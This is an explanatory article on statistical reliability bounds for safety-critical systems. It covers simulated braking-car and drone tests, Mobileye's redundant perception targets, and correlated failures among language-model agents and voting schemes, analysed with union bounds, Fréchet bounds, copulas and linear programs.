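The number of simulations is almost the same. Of the 3.04-percentage-point gain, 2.55 points come from the higher success rate and 0.49 from the smaller statistical margin of a larger sample. Both parts depend on the 1,876 runs that the tool did not simulate. Longer testing without the specifications would not match this gain, because the bound for the car would level off near 92.9%.

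The overall failure rate was 6.1% in the ordinary tests and 3.6% in the other campaign. The difference is more than five standard errors, even though both campaigns used the same Scenic program and checked the same perception contract. If the simulated radar and laser had met their specifications, there would have been no failures in the ordinary tests under the conditions that the specifications cover, and the two rates would have been about the same.

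The simplest explanation is that the simulated sensors violate the specifications that Vin and colleagues assumed. The radar model is more likely to fail as the car in front gets narrower, so it could still sometimes fail at widths above 1.8 m. To explain the difference, perception would have to fail in about 7.5% of the runs where the specifications apply. The 95.59% figure would then be false for the simulated system, because the ordinary tests imply a success probability of at most about 95.0%, also at 99.9% confidence.

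The stated confidence of 99.8% does not cover this kind of error, because it assumes that the sensor specifications are correct. It accounts only for chance error in the tests and brake measurements. A manufacturer could check the specifications by simulating some of the runs that the tool would skip. At a failure rate of 7.5%, a hundred such runs would almost certainly include at least one failure.

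### The drone

The drone must stay more than 1 m from a wall and from the floor. It estimates its position in two ways, by satellite and with a camera and motion sensors. The specifications guarantee an error of at most 0.3 m for the satellite system when reception is good, and for the camera system in horizontal winds of up to 6 m/s. When reception is poor, the satellite error can reach 1.5 m. The drone uses whichever estimate puts it closer to the obstacle. A speed limiter, which Vin and colleagues verified in Lean, reduces the commanded approach speed to zero by the time the estimated clearance falls to 3.2 m. They also assume a specification for how the drone responds to commands in moderate wind.

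This time the baseline tests the whole system. The drone met its contract in all 1,752 runs, which gives the 99.61% bound calculated above. In the other campaign, the tool simulated 1,738 runs without a failure and counted another 1,980 as successes because the specifications covered them. With 3,718 successes, the bound is 99.81%. The limit on the failure probability falls from 0.39% to 0.19%, entirely because of the runs that the tool counted without simulating.

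The two campaigns agree, unlike those for the car. About 930 of the baseline runs should have taken place in conditions that the specifications cover, and none failed. But from 930 successes we can only conclude, at 99.9% confidence, that the failure probability in these conditions is below 0.74%. If that probability were 0.4%, the weak merge formula would give about 99.6%, and the gain would disappear. The tests are consistent with the specifications but too few to confirm them at the precision the result requires.

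### From the simulator to the road

Vin and colleagues used no neural network in the braking tests. They modelled the camera by adding a small, normally distributed error to the true distance, and used similarly simple models for the radar and the laser. ScenicProver can work with more realistic sensors if the simulator provides them, but the 94.59% figure is not evidence about any real vision network.

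With a real network, the simulator would still differ from the road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured this difference for a self-driving car that turned right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They built a digital copy of a test track in California, used Scenic to search for safe and unsafe simulated cases, and repeated some of them on the track with a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Of the unsafe cases, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy.

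An engineer can include this gap as one more term in the union bound:

P(unsafe in reality) ≤ P(unsafe in simulation) + P(safe in simulation but unsafe in reality).

Fremont and colleagues chose their track tests to represent different kinds of behaviour, so their percentages are not estimates for random runs or for a drone, but they do indicate how large the last term could be. If it were 6.7%, the drone's 99.81% would fall to about 93.1%. The difference between 99.61% and 99.81% would then hardly matter, and more simulation would not help, because only tests outside the simulator can measure this term.

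## Redundant perception for self-driving cars: aiming at one failure in a billion hours

The drone's simulated flights put an upper bound of about one in 500 runs on its probability of failure. For self-driving cars, engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers, proposed a limit of one fatal failure in a billion hours of driving. No test fleet could drive long enough to confirm such a rate. The engineers therefore suggested testing several perception subsystems separately, each to a much weaker standard, and combining the results. This approach needs far less data, but only if the subsystems rarely make errors at the same time.

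### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system has a small probability p of failing in each hour, independently of other hours, its probability of running for n hours without a failure is about e^(−np). As with the drone's failure-free runs, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p therefore takes ln(20)/p, or about 3/p, hours without a failure. For p = 10⁻⁹, that is 3 billion hours, roughly what 10 million Americans drive in a year. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. One billion failure-free hours would not be enough, because a car that averages one failure per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing them without one.

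In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix faults, also need too much testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a period of safe operation should raise confidence in a system. Their example was an airliner that must have less than one accident in a billion hours. The flying done before certification adds almost nothing to people's prior confidence in it.

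*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), has the best-known calculation of how far self-driving cars must drive to show they are safe. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Crashes of all kinds are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough for them.

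In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025), the software researcher Derek Jones criticized the 400-year figure, pointing out that 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what evidence could justify letting such cars onto the road in large numbers, which somebody has already decided to do by the time 100,000 of them are driving.

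### Two votes out of three

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua put the human rate at one fatal accident in a million hours and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one in a billion hours. (At 30 miles per hour, Kalra and Paddock's figure gives one death in about 3 million hours, which would make that target about 330 times safer than human drivers.) Shalev-Shwartz and his coauthors add that any change to the planning software would invalidate the miles already driven as evidence of safety.

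Their solution for planning is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules on matters such as following distance and right of way. They prove that a car that follows these rules and perceives its surroundings correctly never causes an accident. Perception errors can still cause accidents, but engineers can count these errors on recorded drives and test new software on the same recordings. Testing on recordings assumes that the car's own decisions have little effect on what its sensors record.

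Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous perception error: misses, where the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, and ghosts, where it treats a safe situation as dangerous and may brake hard in front of another car. Each of three subsystems, for instance one each for camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classifies every situation as safe or dangerous, and the car uses the majority result.

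The braking car in the previous section needed all its modules to work, so adding up their failure probabilities was enough. With a majority vote, the car fails only if two subsystems fail together, and their separate error rates say little about how often that happens. If each fails with probability p, both could fail together with any probability from 0 to p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore need an assumption about dependence. They call two errors r₁ and r₂ one-sided c-approximately independent if

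P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c × P(r₁) × P(r₂).

Fully independent errors satisfy this with c = 1. A larger c allows the errors to coincide more often.

The majority misses a danger only if both subsystems in at least one of the three possible pairs miss it. By the union bound, this has probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². With c = 1, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires p to be at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data are enough, instead of 10⁹.

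Requiring 95% confidence overall raises the figure somewhat. There are six error rates to bound, two for each subsystem, so each bound needs about 99.2% confidence. That takes 4.8/p hours without an error, or 370,000 hours, and the same hours can be used to test all three subsystems. This is still only about 1/8,000 of 3 billion hours.

### How many errors the subsystems may share

The joint probability of two errors is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The product cp is therefore the largest share of one subsystem's errors that another may make at the same time. These are the requirements for a total of 10⁻⁹ per hour:

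| c | Each subsystem may have one error of each kind in | Share of errors that another subsystem may make too | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77,000 hours | 1 in 77,000 | 370,000 |
| 10 | 240,000 hours | 1 in 24,000 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 770,000 hours | 1 in 7,700 | 3.7 million |
| 1,000 | 2.4 million hours | 1 in 2,400 | 12 million |
| 600,000 | 60 million hours | 1 in 100 | 290 million |

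Setting c to 1,000 is less generous than it looks, because it allows only one error in 2,400 to be shared. If the subsystems share one error in a hundred, the test takes 290 million hours. Redundancy still helps, since this is a tenth of the original 3 billion, but each subsystem would need an error rate nearly 800 times lower than if the errors were independent.

Subsystems can have a high c even if no single fault affects them both. Suppose all errors occur in the worst 1% of hours, say in dense fog, and the subsystems fail independently within those hours. Each then fails with probability 100p in a foggy hour, and both fail with probability (100p)². Over all hours, the joint probability is 0.01 × (100p)² = 100p², so c is 100.

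Counting joint errors is an impractical way to measure c, because they must occur less than once in a billion hours. After 370,000 hours without a joint error, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors occur less than about once in 120,000 hours. Looking only at the hours in which the camera fails doesn't help either. To show that the radar shares fewer than one in 77,000 camera errors, engineers would need about 230,000 camera errors, none of them shared. At one camera error per 77,000 hours, that would take 18 billion hours.

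Engineers could measure how often the subsystems share milder errors, which are more frequent, and assume that the same pattern holds for serious errors. Some developers similarly count disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, as a substitute for accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves object that the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in rare, difficult cases. The relation between mild and serious perception errors could also fail in those cases.

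The value of c also depends on the length of a trial. Mobileye later planned to combine two complete systems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. According to the Ars Technica article *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem* (2018), the company argued that if each system makes an error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two make one together less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. The same multiplication in minutes gives 54 billion hours, and independent errors that last a second would coincide even less often. Counting by the hour therefore leaves room for some dependence, since one-second errors could coincide roughly 1,800 times as often as independent ones and still meet the company's figure. That margin is too small if one error in a hundred has a common cause, because two systems that each make one error in 30,000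 hours would then fail together once in 3 million hours.

### What the physics of the sensors can establish

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small because the sensors work differently, but they do not try to measure it. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect nonexistent ones in the reflections from droplets. These errors are different, so they do not add up to a wrong majority. In heavy fog the lidar would also make the car drive slowly, so unnecessary braking would do little harm.

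These are good reasons to expect fewer shared errors than between three cameras, but they cover only known causes and do not give a value for c. Engineers could measure the error rates in each of fog, low sun and heavy rain, then calculate the dependence that the weather creates. They cannot do this for a cause nobody has thought of, such as an unusual vehicle missing from the training data of all three subsystems. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in the Ars Technica article, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar failures would prove as independent as the company assumes.

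In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli consider a similar proposal for software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer takes a vote. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. Different sensors respond to different physical signals, so they have a better claim to independence than different programs for the same task, but the numerical problem is the same. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but a contract for 10⁻⁹ needs a number for the improvement.

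The voting software can also cause errors. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told Ars Technica that code for combining sensor data brings its own bugs. Redundant sensors don't protect against such a bug, so its full probability counts towards the 10⁻⁹. The voting rule is simple enough to prove correct, but the software that decides whether two sensors have detected the same object may not be.

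### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior evidence might supply the missing number if tests cannot. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to combine such evidence with road tests of a whole car. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some engineering goal. It then uses the distribution that, among all those consistent with this belief, gives the lowest confidence after the test.

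In their example, the goal ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. Before road testing, the engineers believe with probability θ that the car meets this goal, perhaps because they have backed up the neural networks with a simple emergency-stop system that they can verify by conventional means. They want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, meaning that its death rate is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

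If nobody dies in n miles, the worst distribution has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ on ε, the highest rate that meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes on a rate just above p, where the car is too dangerous but as hard as possible to tell from a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after the test is

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

With θ = 0.9, the odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1. A car just worse than a human driver would get through 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time, while a car that meets the goal almost always would. Driving that far without a death therefore raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. That distance is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With θ = 0.1, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. With θ = 0.95, it takes none, because the engineers start out 95% confident.

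The 69 million miles raised their confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence came from the evidence behind the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues note that no amount of driving will support a failure rate below ε, since the engineers claimed nothing about such rates in their prior. Mobileye's 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile at 30 miles per hour, which is below ε, so driving could never support it under this prior.

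The method requires many more miles when deaths occur during the test. In a follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), it needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods after 43 deaths. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended it to tests in which one failure changes the probability that the next run also fails.

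Prior evidence about c would have to be far stronger than 90%. Suppose that each subsystem has one error of each kind in 77,000 hours, and an engineer is 99% sure that the errors are independent. The other 1% goes to the possibility that any two subsystems share one error in a hundred, in which case the car fails with a probability of about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The engineer's overall probability of failure is then

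0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻⁹,

almost nine times the target. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, and more testing of the separate subsystems would not reduce that doubt.

### Mobileye's targets since 2017

Mobileye has kept the redundant design but changed the target. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, published around 2020, Mobileye's Shashua estimated that human drivers have an accident with injuries every 50,000 hours and aimed for one every 50 million hours, a thousand times better. He based the human figure on 6 million such accidents a year in the United States. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply nearly that many reported crashes of all kinds, but only 2.3 million injuries, so the 50,000-hour figure is probably for crashes in general.

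To justify multiplying the two perception systems' error rates, Shashua compared the systems to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison is reasonable for software crashes, but a shared cause, such as falling into water, would make both phones fail. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* states that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each system, while a design that merges the sensor data first would need hundreds of millions of hours.

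*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, November 2024) sets two requirements. The average time between failures must be at least as long as for human drivers, and the car must avoid unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. The first requirement is much weaker than a thousandfold improvement. If it means one crash in 50,000 hours, 150,000 hours without a crash would demonstrate it directly, without assuming independence.

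The company also extended majority voting to questions with more than two answers, such as where the lane is. In the slides *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a primary system that proposes an answer, a guardian that accepts or rejects it, and a fallback that supplies the answer if the guardian rejects the first one. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, as in a majority vote, so the probability of failure is again at most 3cp². They assume full independence, which removes c from the formula. Shashua presented this design again at the CES trade fair in January 2025, as Driving Vision News reported in *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*.

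Actual driving could eventually replace some of these assumptions. Google's self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo, the project's successor, had passed 6 million test miles by May 2018, about 2% of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, according to *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026). A service with 1,000 cars, each driving five hours a day at Shashua's assumed average of 10 miles per hour, would cover 150,000 hours in a month. It would take 15 years to drive 275 million miles and about 1,600 years to drive 3 billion hours.

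## Language-model agents that fail together: bounds with and without independence

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by following written instructions and using software tools, fail often enough that researchers can quickly count their joint failures, whereas the sensors of a self-driving car fail together too rarely for anyone to measure how often it happens. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) counted agents' joint failures in more than 30,000 test missions in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. The three are independent researchers, and one is also affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the contract software that the study evaluates.

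### Multiplying two agents' contracts

In this framework, an agent's contract has preconditions, hard constraints and soft constraints. The agent must never break a hard constraint, such as a spending limit. It may break a soft one by more than a tolerance δ if it recovers within k steps. An agent satisfies the contract at level p if it keeps all the hard constraints with probability at least p and recovers from all its soft violations with probability at least p. Both probabilities are conditional on the preconditions, so an agent cannot reach a high level just because its preconditions rarely hold.

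An earlier version of the framework combined agents by multiplication. If agents A and B satisfy their contracts with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the handoff between them is sound with probability p_h, then both contracts hold with probability at least p_A × p_B × p_h. This requires

P(B succeeds given that A succeeds and the handoff is sound) = P(B succeeds given that the handoff is sound).

If the handoff is sound, B must be equally likely to succeed whether or not A does. This is doubtful if A and B are the same language model with different prompts, because they probably have the same weaknesses.

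### Eighteen thousand missions

In the main experiment, one agent works on a task and hands over to a second, and the mission succeeds only if both meet their contracts. The agents do retail and finance tasks such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scores every answer, counting only violations of hard constraints, so no language model's judgement can make the two agents' results look related.

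The first agent was always Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second was either another copy of it, the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Gemma 3 12B from Google. Each pair ran 6,000 missions:

| Second agent | Both failed | Only the first failed | Only the second failed | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 |
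| Different model, different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 |

With two copies of the same model, at least one agent failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of these, or 90.0%. The first agent failed in 39.4% of all missions and the second in 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%.

Joint failures were therefore about 2.5 times as common as under independence. Although small next to the values of c considered for car sensors, this factor is close to the maximum here. Two agents can't fail together more often than either one fails, which limits the factor to 1/0.394, or 2.54. The factor can be much larger when failures are rarer. In a further test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, that agent failed in only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent failed in all 33, so joint failures were 17 times as common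 as under independence.

Some of this overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. To check this, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the same missions to three agents that never saw each other's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still failed together in 83% to 85% of the missions in which either failed, so the handoff is probably not the main cause.

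The difficulty of the missions may matter more. If 38% of missions are too hard for any model of this size and the rest are easy, any two such models will fail together almost every time either fails. The results with Gemma suggest something like this, because even two models from different vendors failed together in 79% of the missions in which either failed.

### A different model helps, a different vendor may not

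The share of failures that overlap is a poor measure for comparing these pairs, because extra failures by one model alone lower the share without making the other failures any less related. Ministral is a weaker model and failed alone in 757 missions, so the lower share with Ministral (74%) than with Gemma (79%) does not show that staying with the same vendor is better.

The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. For two copies of the same model, these odds are 2,177 to 189 and 52 to 3,582, so the ratio is almost 800. It falls to about 130 with Ministral and about 107 with Gemma.

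Using a different model significantly reduced the odds ratio in the main experiment and in both other arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. Using a different vendor as well had no consistent effect, and in the main experiment the difference between 130 and 107 is within sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted before the tests that a different vendor would reduce the dependence further, and they report that this prediction failed. They chose the odds ratio only after seeing the data, but the statistic they had originally planned also shows less dependence with Gemma than with a second copy of Mistral Small.

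The null result comes from comparing just two models, Ministral and Gemma, so it doesn't show whether mixing vendors is useful in general. The models also differ in ability, and the experiment can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of vendor.

Someone choosing a backup agent would mainly want to know how often the second agent succeeds when the first fails. The table gives 8.0% for a second copy of the same model, 12.7% for Gemma and 2.8% for Ministral. By this measure, Ministral, the weaker model, was worse than a second copy, although its failures were less closely related to the first agent's. A true backup would start from the original task, so it might do better than the second agents in these handoffs.

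### Other measurements from 2026

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, found that using the same model for both stages of a system made almost no difference to the correlation between the stages' errors. The first stage identifies the type of a network attack, and the second identifies the variant. With six open models, the correlation was close to 0 on one dataset and about 0.51 on another. On the second dataset, it was 0.513 when the same model did both stages and 0.509 when different models did them. Pairing each first-stage result with a random second-stage result reduced it to 0.006. The correlation therefore came from cases that were hard for every model. The two stages do different jobs, which may make a model's particular weaknesses less likely to affect both.

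Several groups have tested voting. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program separately and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In the 2026 experiment, AI coding agents wrote the programs, and 48 programs passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

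Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than two thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one input in the million. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every program had to follow.

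*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

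A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read chemical hazard statements and found that voting gave no clear gain over the best model, though they tested only nine substances. They calculate that if the voting step itself failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle-ranked model.

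Different models can also fail together because they read the same faulty data. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) therefore count the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead enough reviewers to approve an action. If approval takes three of five reviewers, and three of the five read the same outdated database, that number is one. Adding reviewers can't increase the number of faults needed unless the required number of approvals also rises. This is a mathematical result, and they tested the mechanism only in simulations.

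Shared errors also weaken alarms that go off when two systems disagree. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two conventional classifiers were each wrong in about 20% of cases and both wrong in 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The two agreed in 57% of the cases that the combined system got wrong, so a disagreement alarm would have missed most of that system's errors.

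Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues used mid-sized models in their main experiment and do not claim that their figures hold for the strongest models.

### The limits that separate success rates allow

Suppose we know only that m parts work with probabilities p₁ to p_m. The Fréchet bounds give the full range of possible values for the probability that all of them work:

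max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all work) ≤ the smallest of p₁ to p_m.

The lower limit is the union bound, stated for success instead of failure. As with the braking car's modules, the system reaches this limit if no two parts fail in the same run. It reaches the upper limit if the other parts fail only in runs where the weakest part also fails. If the failure probabilities add up to 1 or more, every run could contain a failure, so the lower limit is 0.

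The same formula applies to failures. Two parts that fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂ both fail with a probability of at most the smaller of the two. These are the results for parts that each work with probability 0.99:

| Parts | All work: lower limit | All work: product | All work: upper limit | All fail: product | All fail: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 |
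| 4 | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.01 |

Suppose each of m parts fails with probability q. If all the parts must work, assuming independence makes little difference as long as mq is small, because the product (1 − q)^m exceeds the lower limit 1 − mq by only about m(m − 1)q²/2. For backups, the assumption matters even with two parts, because the probability that both fail could be as high as q, which is a hundred times the product q² when q = 0.01.

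The agents in the experiment have success rates far below 0.99, so the lower limit soon reaches 0. For four parts, it is 0 when their average success rate is 0.75 or less.

### When the product is too low and when it is too high

The missions with two copies of the same model show both kinds of error:

| Event | Lower limit | Product | Measured | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 23.4% | 38.1% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
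| Both agents fail | 0% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

The measured figure is 21.6 percentage points above the product in both rows. This is no coincidence, because with two parts the difference is always their covariance, a measure of how strongly their results go together:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + covariance

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + covariance

If the covariance between two parts' successes is positive, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent underestimates the reliability of a system that needs both parts and overestimates that of a system in which either part can back up the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model. This advice is essential for backups, but in their main experiment both agents had to succeed, and multiplication would have predicted a success rate of 38%, compared with the system's 60%.

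With three or more parts, multiplying their success rates can overstate the chance that all of them work, even when every pair is positively correlated. Li constructs an example in which no part fails in 4% of runs, exactly one fails in 69%, and all three fail in 27%. Each part fails in half of all runs, and any two fail together in 27%, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. All three work in only 4% of runs, but the product of their success rates is 12.5%.

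Multiplying success probabilities is always valid if each one refers to the runs in which all earlier parts succeeded. In the main experiment, the first agent succeeded in 60.6% of missions, and the second succeeded in 98.6% of those. The product is the measured 59.7%. An engineer can therefore test the second agent on the first agent's successful outputs and multiply the two success rates without assuming independence.

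### Copulas

Another approach is to build a statistical model of the dependence. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that every joint distribution consists of the separate distributions and a copula C that joins them:

F(x₁, …, x_m) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_m(x_m)).

Here F_i(x_i) is the probability that the i-th quantity is at most x_i, and F is the probability that all the quantities are within their limits. If two parts have failure probabilities q₁ and q₂, the probability that both fail is C(q₁, q₂). The copula for independence is C(u, v) = uv, and the Fréchet bounds are max(0, u + v − 1) and min(u, v).

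If the quantities are continuous, the joint distribution determines the copula completely. Parts that simply work or fail determine it at only a few points, and many copulas agree at those points. The engineer then has to pick a family of copulas. A common choice is the Gaussian copula with one shared factor, which gives each part a hidden score

λZ + √(1 − λ²) × ε_i,

where Z is the same for all parts, ε_i is separate for each, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. A part works if its score is below a threshold. For agents, Z could stand for the difficulty of the mission, and λ for how much that difficulty matters.

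Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each work with probability 0.6, and λ = 0.8. Any two of them both work with probability 0.465, and all three work with probability 0.392. A different joint distribution has exactly the same probabilities for every component and every pair, but all three work with probability only 0.330:

| Components that work | Gaussian copula | Alternative |
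|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| 1 | 18.5% | 0% |
| None | 20.4% | 26.5% |

The lowest possible probability that all three components work is 0.330. The first component works in 60% of runs. The first and second both work in 46.5% of runs, and so do the first and third. These two groups of runs both fall within the same 60%, so they must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0% of runs.

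More data does not fix the error if the engineer fits the copula to single components and pairs, because the estimate converges to 0.392 while the truth may be 0.330. In a simulation of the alternative distribution, a nominal 95% lower bound from the fitted Gaussian copula was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% with 2,000. With few missions, the bound was sometimes correct only because its statistical margin was wide. When the data came from a Gaussian copula, the bound was correct about 95% of the time at every sample size.

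Anyone who runs all three components together can count how often they all work, and would notice the difference between 39% and 33%. The danger is greatest when engineers have tested the components only in pairs.

### A linear program over every possible dependence

It is possible to use measured joint successes without choosing a copula. With m parts, each run follows one of 2^m patterns of success and failure. A linear program treats the probabilities of these patterns as unknowns and solves this problem:

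minimise the probability of the pattern in which all parts work, subject to

- every probability being at least 0,
- all the probabilities adding up to 1, and
- for each group of parts tested together, the patterns in which the whole group works adding up to the measured rate.

The program searches every joint distribution that fits the measurements, so its minimum is a valid lower bound under any form of dependence. The same measurements can't support a higher bound, because some joint distribution that fits them reaches the minimum. To allow for sampling error, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each measured rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval and use the union bound so that all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

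They applied this to four copies of Mistral Small that had each worked on the same 717 missions. All four succeeded in 53.3% of them.

| Measured success rates | Range if the rates were exact | Lower bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs (10 rates) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Single agents, pairs and groups of three (14 rates) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the groups of three raised the lower bound by almost 17 percentage points without any new missions. It also narrowed the range to less than one point, so the remaining uncertainty about dependence hardly matters. Most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.53 comes from sampling error. The program may set every rate to whichever end of its interval gives the worst result, and these errors add up. Running more missions would reduce this sampling error, although it would not correct the error from a wrong copula.

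The agents in this test were meant to vote, and the vote succeeds if at least three of the four agents do, so 0.4116 is not a bound on how often the vote succeeds. The same method could give that bound by minimising the total probability of the five patterns with at least three successes.

Four parts have 16 patterns, but twenty have about a million and fifty have about 10¹⁵, so the full program is practical only for small systems. Li describes a simpler bound for larger ones. It adds up all the failure probabilities, as in the union bound, and then, for every part except the first, subtracts the probability that the part fails together with one chosen earlier part. For three parts that always fail together with probability q, this gives 3q − 2q = q, which is exact. Subtracting the overlaps of all three pairs would wrongly give 3q − 3q = 0.

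### Running the whole pipeline

An engineer who can run all the parts together can measure how often the system works without any of these methods. All four agents succeeded in 382 of the 717 four-agent missions. From this count, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound of about 0.50 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.41 from the linear program on the same data. The direct bound is tighter because it uses only one measured rate and so needs only one statistical margin.

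Li's two-stage attack-detection system gives a similar comparison. Each stage had a target error rate of 5%, so the union bound limits the chance of an error in either stage to 10%. Testing both stages together gave an average upper bound of 8.6%, while combining separate measurements of the stages and their overlap gave 9.9%. These tests used between 1,376 and 3,500 cases for each dataset. With a few hundred cases, testing both stages together gave 12.4%, which is looser than the union bound.

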